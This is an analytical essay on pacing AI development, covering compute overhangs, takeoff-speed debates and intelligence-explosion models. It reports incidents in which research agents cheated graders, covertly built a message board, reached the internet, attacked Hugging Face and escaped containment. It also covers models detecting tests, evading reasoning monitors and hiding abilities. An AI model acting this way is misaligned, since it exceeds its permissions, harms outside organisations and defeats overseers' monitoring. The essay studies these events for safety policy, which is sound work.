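A limit that exactly matched supply would store up no chips, but it wouldn't slow anything either. To slow AI without an overhang, a government has to slow the growth of the chip supply. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the effect of slower compute growth. In the model, halving the growth rate of all the compute used for research and development eventually halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. The model extrapolates from steady past trends, so it may not hold once AI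 systems do most of the research.

### Using up the overhang by building more chips

Anyone who wants to speed up now to prevent a jump later has a similar problem. In early 2024, critics pointed out that Altman was trying to raise money to hugely expand chip production, even though OpenAI's case for moving quickly depended on spare chips being scarce.

Racing to build chips can make takeoff both earlier and faster. Suppose takeoff begins once compute and methods have together improved by 6 OOMs from today. In one world, each contributes 3 OOMs. In another, companies build chips much faster, so compute contributes 5 and methods only 1. The second world may reach takeoff sooner, and it has 100 times as much compute when it does, which makes research ten times as fast by Gan's square-root rule. It also has 2 more OOMs of improvements in methods left to find, which AI researchers could then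 discover quickly.

Defenders of rapid building reply that developers would use new chips immediately and learn from each system along the way, so no idle stock would build up and cause a sudden jump. This may well make growth more continuous, but continuous growth can still be very fast, and developers could later switch chips from serving customers to AI research. The worry about overhang is a fair reason to use existing chips and models instead of letting them accumulate, but it isn't a reason to build more chips.

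## What if danger arrives at a threshold?

An overhang could turn slow progress into a sudden jump, but danger might also arrive suddenly without one. A gradual approach might then give people little warning, and stopping well short of the dangerous point could be wiser.

People who expect AI to become dangerous "suddenly" may mean different things. Some may mean that capability itself will jump, because someone finds a new method that makes the next system far more capable than any before it. A limit on compute would not prevent this, because the new method may need no extra compute. A limit on measured capability would forbid the jump, but a developer might find out only after training the system that it had broken the limit.

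Capability could also grow smoothly while its effects jump. For example, a system only slightly better than the last one might be the first that can escape its developer's network and stay free. A speed limit puts more time between the last harmless system and the first dangerous one, but the extra time helps only if people can tell from the harmless system that the danger is coming.

Or growth could stay smooth but accelerate until people can't keep up, perhaps because AI systems help build their successors. A speed limit suits this problem best, since it directly restricts the growth rate.

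### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known debate on this took place in 2021 between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual change, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects sudden change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

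At the time of the debate, world output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing 2.8% a year. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. If Christiano is right, the world will go through several years of obvious upheaval before growth becomes truly extreme, and governments and researchers can use those years to prepare. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

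His main argument is that if someone can build an impressive machine today, someone could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful one a year ago. The histories of ships, computers and chess programs mostly show this kind of steady improvement.

Some of Yudkowsky's replies argue that AI's visible effects may stay small even as its capabilities grow. Governments can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, so economic output might barely rise even when AI could do a great deal, but an AI would not need government permission to destroy the world. AI systems might also hide what they can do. Suppose an AI that wants to destroy humanity has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months and needs 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best strategy is to look weak for a year, so outside observers would see little change before the catastrophe.

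Yudkowsky also thinks that capability itself will jump. The first nuclear bomb was not a larger version of a weaker one, and the Wright brothers did not succeed by making a failed aeroplane's wings four times as long. His favourite example is human evolution, in which the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

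Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make their descendants much better at both. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they will probably have already made any easy change that would make a product ten times better. Yudkowsky partly accepts this, but points out that evolution selected human brains for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet those brains could also build nuclear power plants.

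Christiano's answer seems strong for the abilities that companies sell, but it is weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to produce, such as evading monitors or coordinating with other copies of the same model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things nobody had asked them to do. A measure of useful skills could therefore rise smoothly while a dangerous skill appeared abruptly.

The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gives Christiano's view some support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of capabilities began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies adopted these methods. An important new technique made scores rise faster but did not produce a single large jump. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds no acceleration on another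 index, built from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

### A takeoff of three or four years

Even if Christiano is right that there will be no jump, people may not have long to react. Astral Codex Ten compares a gradual takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though no point on it is much higher than the one a millimetre away. The comparison comes from a discussion of a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

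Davidson ranks AI systems by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute. He asks how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He estimates that this would require 1 to 9 orders of magnitude more effective compute, most likely about 4. Progress accelerates because investors fund larger training runs after early successes and AI does a growing share of the research. In his central forecast, the transition takes about three years, and AI far better than humans follows within another year.

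The last part goes quickly because training a model takes far more compute than running it. In one of Davidson's examples, researchers need 4 million person-years of work to double the quality of AI software. A company that has just trained a human-level AI can run 100 million copies of it, and those copies could do this work in a month or less.

The copies might not be so productive in practice, because adding more of them achieves little if they have to wait for new chips or for a training run to finish. Davidson's model includes such bottlenecks, at a strength typical of similar economic cases, and they slow the takeoff but don't prevent it.

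A speed limit would greatly slow progress along this path. At 0.2 OOMs of effective compute a year, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs would take 20 years, and even the smallest gap Davidson considers would take five. But the limit would have to cover algorithms as well as chips, because most of the late acceleration in his model comes from software.

### How AI research could feed on itself

Yudkowsky thinks steady trends from the past are a poor guide once AI does the research. Chip density doubled about every 18 months when human engineers designed the chips. A mind that ran a million times as fast would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange if it still needed 18 months to double the density.

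An opposing effect slows progress, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines which effect is stronger if AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

Forethought starts with a simple example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling needs more papers, because the easy ideas are gone, but there are now twice as many researchers to write them. The pace of later doublings depends on how many more papers each one needs.

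| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed triple each time | Papers needed double each time | Papers needed grow 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |

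If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress fades. If it grows by a factor of only 1.5, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Physical limits would end the process before that, but nobody knows how far it would get first.

Forethought summarises this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling then takes

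2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before it. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

Progress could be very fast even while it is slowing. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months, when AI was already as good at research as people are. If r is 3, the whole series of doublings would take less than three months.

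Forethought thinks r is probably above 1. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles. These figures are only rough guides to language models. Some measure how efficiently developers can train a system, but the example above depends on how efficiently they can run it.

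Fixed compute might also stop the acceleration, because researchers need chips for experiments and each new generation of AI may take months to train. Forethought thinks better algorithms could shorten both the experiments and the training. Some methods also help only in very large training runs, which a company with a fixed number of chips could not attempt. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this weakens the case for an explosion, but probably only a little.

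None of this requires a jump in capability. Forethought mentions that governments could deliberately aim for steady exponential growth, which would be a speed limit. In the accelerating case, such a limit would get increasingly hard to keep. After ten doublings, the company could run 1,024 AI researchers but would need only 58 of them to double its software every two months. To stay within the limit, the other 966 would have to do something else. If all 1,024 worked on capability, the next doubling would take about three and a half days.

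### Is AI research already accelerating?

AI clearly does much of the work of building AI now. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

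The company also asks each new model to make the same small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 its best model made the program about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Claude's judgement about what to do next is harder to assess. Anthropic took 129 moments when a human researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. But when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

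If AI cannot learn this kind of judgement, people will hold up the rest of the process. If tasks only people can do make up a tenth of the work, the whole can't go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided stronger evidence of acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that capability at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of this speedup to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

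Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the research work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much more. She reasons that capability depends on both compute and methods, so if faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, methods must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments, and the experiments need compute. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or about 4 to 9 times. Because ideas also get harder to find, she guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff had informally reported about 12 times.

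Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is less sure. The assessment persuaded him that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but in *Updates from METR report* (2026) he says that whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way". A doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of compute stops extra labour from helping at all, but a shortage could still appear later, when AI researchers have far more ideas than they have chips to test them.

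METR's tests of public models suggest that judgement is still a weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

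Both sides of the takeoff debate can cite these findings. Christiano said that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it, and this has happened. But world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. If AI research is fully automated soon, the economy may not give the warning his test was meant to capture.

### A sharp bend in pretraining loss

Another sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI. Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly to help companies agree on how to pace development. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

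*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, for METR, 2026) analyses the results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, mostly through later stages of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure. Two broader indices of capability show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's tentative explanation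 for the gap, which is that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers.

The bend may also have little to do with AI doing research. A forum user argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the company was using up an overhang, and the rate should fall again when the stored improvements run out. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be a measurement error.

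The data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved very quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about why. METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence that AI is accelerating AI research, because the investigators examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff.

Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A regulator could watch loss fall smoothly and still not know which value is dangerous.

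### The case for stopping short

Suppose people can no longer correct an AI system beyond some level of capability, because it can copy itself elsewhere or prevent anyone from shutting it down. If the first system past that level has a serious fault, people will not get a chance to fix it. Slow growth helps people fix the faults that appear before that level. But a system that cannot yet escape may behave well only because misbehaving would get it shut down, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with more power.

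For example, suppose this level is ten times today's capability. If capability grows tenfold a year, developers reach it in one year. If a speed limit holds growth to a doubling each year, they reach it in 3.3 years. Suppose also that the first system past the level has a 30% chance of a fatal fault, and that nothing people learn beforehand changes this. The chance of disaster is 30% either way, and the speed limit only delays it by 2.3 years. A cap below the dangerous level avoids this risk as long as the cap holds.

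A cap has another advantage when nobody knows where the threshold is. Governments can hold AI at a level that people have already used for some time without losing control. Under a speed limit, someone has to recognise the threshold before developers cross it.

Even some supporters of pacing want one firm limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that because of the uncertainties about alignment "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, warns in *When AI builds itself* that the rare faults in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as each model builds the next, until people lose control.

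The weak point in the case for a cap is its assumption that nothing people learn before the threshold will help. If Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from today's models, some of those lessons will probably apply to stronger ones. If 2.3 extra years of research reduced the chance of a fatal fault from 30% to 10%, the speed limit would be very valuable.

A cap on compute might also fail to stop the process that people fear most, because in Forethought's example capability grows without more chips. A useful cap would have to limit what AI systems can do, or how much AI research they may do without people.

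### Would the evidence come in time?

A speed limit does not have to keep rising. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who suggests limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. If developers never reached it, permitted growth would be zero and the limit would work as a cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive limit, which can also stop rising if the evidence is bad.

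This is a good reply if a regulator can see the danger before developers reach it. Forethought's example suggests that this could be difficult once AI does all the research. For the first two months, fading progress and accelerating progress look the same. If a regulator waits for three doublings before concluding that progress is accelerating, 4.6 months will have passed and only 3.4 will remain before the doublings become infinitely fast. If it then takes three months to impose a stop, the software's efficiency will have doubled ten times by the end of them, to more than a thousand times its starting level. Real bottlenecks would probably allow more time, but a regulator would be much safer acting on evidence from before full automation.

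Some such evidence arrived late, in 2026. METR published its assessment after progress at Anthropic had been running at about twice its old rate for around a year. If the time horizon kept doubling about every four months, it rose about eightfold in that year. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

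The public also saw only part of the evidence. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. A government with a legal right to the data could have learned more, and sooner. It would still have faced a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and might reasonably have waited if the true figure was near the bottom and intervened immediately if it was near the top.

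Other kinds of danger may produce no early evidence. If a new method makes capability jump, the first sign may be the dangerous system itself. If an AI hides its abilities, its test results will make growth look slow and safe, and a regulator who trusted them might raise the limit.

Much therefore depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Letting growth continue until someone proves danger could be fatal if the evidence comes late. If developers must prove safety first, late evidence only causes delay, but there will be false alarms. For example, a regulator might have halted OpenAI's work over the bend in its loss curve, even if the company had only repaired its pretraining. Anthropic writes that any credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. It also warns that people may never build the tools needed to tell which path AI is on.

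## What has releasing AI in stages shown?

Companies have released AI in stages since 2019, which provides some evidence of how long people take to notice and correct faults. A speed limit helps most if it leaves much more time between models than people need to do this. In the best-documented cases, someone had usually seen something odd well before anyone acted on it, and a quick fix came long before a lasting one.

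### From staged release to iterative deployment

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. The company held back the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and abuse. It first published a version with 124 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), then larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

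Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI and its partners looked for misuse and tested how readers reacted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019), people surveyed by Cornell University researchers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version and 6.07 for the one below that. By the time it released the full model, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse and had a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text.

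OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 went smoothly, but it was a weak test of the method because no serious fault appeared. It also showed how little time one company can gain by acting alone. In August 2019, two Brown University graduates published their own replica of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

OpenAI released a single system, GPT-2, in stages. Iterative deployment extends this idea to a series of systems. A company releases a somewhat stronger model, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition lets people and institutions understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it, and that developers handle problems best by learning quickly and adjusting carefully.

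OpenAI kept this approach in 2026. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out the company's outlook in April, and TechRadar quoted him on it in the headline of *We will learn quickly and course-correct* (2026). In August he told an interviewer that "Society and the model will evolve together", meaning that social choices should steer AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). By the end of November, the company also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which iterative deployment does not provide. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports such limits but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

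### The flattering chatbot of April 2025

Iterative deployment worked fairly well when OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

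The episode lasted about five days from the start of the release, but the first sign came before it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers had already thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so it decided to go ahead.

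One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so a trial that measured approval was poorly suited to finding this fault. The wider release exposed it because many people used the model in ordinary conversations and complained publicly.

Restoring the old model removed the problem, but OpenAI still had to learn how to build a new model without it, which took longer. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, a little over three months after the faulty update. In the system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks), it reported that GPT-5's main chat model had a sycophancy score about a third of GPT-4o's.

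### Claude Mythos and the backlog of software flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. The company gave a preview version to a limited group of organisations, rather than the public, so that they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model.

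This kind of staged release deals with a different problem from the one with GPT-4o. Mythos did what its users asked, and most of the faults were in other people's software. Anthropic could restrict the model in a day, but thousands of repairs depended on people outside the company.

Those repairs have been slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About seven months after the announcement, the ledger showed fixes for roughly 4% of these flaws. The true proportion may be higher if some maintainers fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, and some of the reports may have been recent.

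A slowdown helps the maintainers, who know what is wrong and mostly need time to write, test and distribute the repairs. After the summer's incidents, Altman likewise said on a podcast that AI developers might have to slow down so that society could strengthen its defenses against new capabilities. But defenders needed Mythos to find the flaws. Delaying the model for everyone would have left those flaws undiscovered, at least until someone else built something similar. Giving it to defenders early and to everyone else much later makes better use of the time.

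OpenAI followed roughly this plan with its Astra model. After a few days of internal tests, it concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, the level at which its policy required extra safeguards. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At the start of September, Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, would get Astra's full cyber abilities at first, and that OpenAI would watch how the model performed and then widen access.

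Astra is a good example of early detection. The company found a dangerous ability before release, within days of testing for it, and already had a policy for what should happen next.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. In May and June 2026, the company began training several research models for internal use. Many of their agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But on 12 May, one agent left a note for the others in a shared software service. Agents gradually turned the service into a message board, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet.

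OpenAI's staff had three chances to recognise the problem before the agents broke into Hugging Face:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled the later emergency did not know about the message board.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board. They decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
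- On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed the shared service. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another one.

The agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, this time about the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems. Investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

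OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training. During one earlier training run, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden answers, and the training sometimes rewarded them for cheating. For example, one agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high score. OpenAI found the trend only when it reviewed the records after the attack.

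The test itself made matters worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches as they spent longer on a task. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

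OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the estimate may make the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI improved them after studying this incident. A day's warning is also little time if staff respond as they did on 27 June.

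OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. In June, the evaluation kept running after an unclear warning. Under the new rule, staff would pause it after an equally unclear warning if the system ranked that warning among the most severe. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

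Anthropic had also missed similar problems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to discover it. One model had tried to access money without permission, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

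Faults this rare are hard to find with spot checks. If each of the four incidents appears in a single record, someone who read 1,000 records at random would have about a 3% chance of seeing at least one. Reading 10,000 would raise that to about 25%. Anthropic found the incidents by searching all the records once it knew what to look for.

### Correction times and the gap between models

The table counts from the first known sign of each problem, even if nobody understood it at the time.

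| Case | First known sign | Recognition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Before release on 24 April 2025 | 27 April | Old version restored by about 29 April, less sycophantic successor on 7 August |
| Flaws found by Claude Mythos | By 7 April 2026 | By 7 April | About 4% marked as fixed by November |
| Claude's unauthorised access | April 2026 | After 21 July | No date for a lasting remedy |
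| Hugging Face incident | 12 May 2026 | 19 to 20 July | Evaluations began to stop on 19 July, largest training run restarted on 28 August |
| Astra's cyber ability | Early August 2026 | 6 August | Restricted release from about the start of September |

In the Hugging Face case, 68 days passed between the first message and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluations. Putting new safeguards in place and restarting the largest training run took another 40 days. If METR's time horizon kept growing tenfold a year, it would roughly double in those 108 days.

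The gap between releases was much shorter. OpenAI was preparing Astra's first restricted release at the start of September, and by 28 September it was deciding whether to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much stronger a model is, so this may have been a small step. But a correction that takes more than three months can easily outlast several releases. OpenAI was also training several research models at once in May and June, so the gap between models inside the company may have been even shorter.

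An OpenAI team first saw the Hugging Face problem after about two weeks, but it took another seven or eight weeks for the right people to understand its importance. Testers had also noticed something wrong with GPT-4o before its release. In both cases, OpenAI had the information but no rule requiring anyone to act on it. By contrast, nobody appears to have seen the Anthropic incidents until the company searched for them.

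Time is more useful once people know what needs fixing. OpenAI had to isolate its experiments, extend its monitoring and change how it trained models to stop when a task was impossible. Software maintainers still have thousands of flaws to repair. The Center for AI Safety expects it to take years to make computer security strong enough to contain AI reliably. If that is right, a year's slowdown would help with containment but would not be enough to make it reliable.

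These cases support slower growth mainly as a way to give people time to correct known problems. Better monitoring and a clear duty to stop seem more useful for detecting problems, and companies could have adopted both without changing how fast they built new models.

### The pauses of 2026

Before the summer, companies had mostly discussed pausing as something they might do later. Anthropic had once committed to pause training powerful models if it could no longer control their capabilities, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

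Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It resumed some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

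Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone, since Astra's cyber ability had also triggered OpenAI's own policy. It held back its largest reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August after setting stricter safety and security requirements.

The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and its shutdown mechanism failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that during the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, and within hours it again paused the training of its latest models.

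OpenAI set no end date for this second pause. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This pause was closer to an adaptive speed limit than the two-week pause, because restarting depended on evidence. But OpenAI judged that evidence itself and did not say publicly how much confidence would be enough.

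Three days after the second pause began, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Since persistence had contributed to the Hugging Face attack, the company appears to have applied a lesson from one model to a later one before releasing it.

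In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei also listed paused launches among the company's voluntary safety measures, along with the experimental 14-day wait before it uses a stronger model for capability research.

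Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the time horizon kept growing tenfold a year, it would increase by about 30% in six weeks and by 9% in two. Giving up either amount of time would be a real sacrifice in a close race, but both are short compared with the 108 days OpenAI needed to go from the first message to restarting its largest run.

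It is also hard to tell how much the pauses slowed AI development. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another reader pointed out that the company was also moving many capability researchers to safety work, which would be a lot to give up if the pause were only for show.

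There were similar doubts about OpenAI. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, suggests that companies might want to cut spending before going public, be short of computing power, or be trying to keep out competitors. He also takes seriously the possibility that what they saw frightened them. OpenAI's pauses followed publicly documented failures, so safety was probably a large part of the reason. To know how much development each company gave up, outsiders would need records of how it used its chips before, during and after a pause.

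### Faults that appear before release

Iterative deployment assumes that a company learns about a model's faults by letting people use it. The Hugging Face attack, however, came from an internal evaluation.

OpenAI had, if anything, protected the public better than itself. When it later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, in some cases models tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. The company had developed these protections for released products but did not apply them to the original evaluation, partly to measure what the models could do without restraint. Companies could use more of what they learn from releases inside their own laboratories, but someone has to make sure they do.

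### Models that recognise tests

Companies test models before release to find faults, but this works less well if models can tell they are being tested. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models records of tests and real use and asked which was which. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

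Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

The usual worry is that a model will behave well in tests and badly after release. Only real use would then reveal the problem, which makes gradual release more important. It also becomes more dangerous, because the first users are exposed to a fault that the tests missed.

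The Hugging Face agents caused a different problem. They behaved worse because they knew they were taking a test. Many had found the correct answers days earlier by cheating, but had read that the grader would also check how they got the answers. These agents kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it, so the extra attacks could not have improved their scores.

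### Releases and competition

Developers learn from releasing a model, but a release also shows competitors what is possible and what customers will pay for. The copy of GPT-2 was an early example, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had a much larger effect. Google had developed much of the underlying technology but, as Siegler notes, it was unprepared for the race, and it then hurried to catch up.

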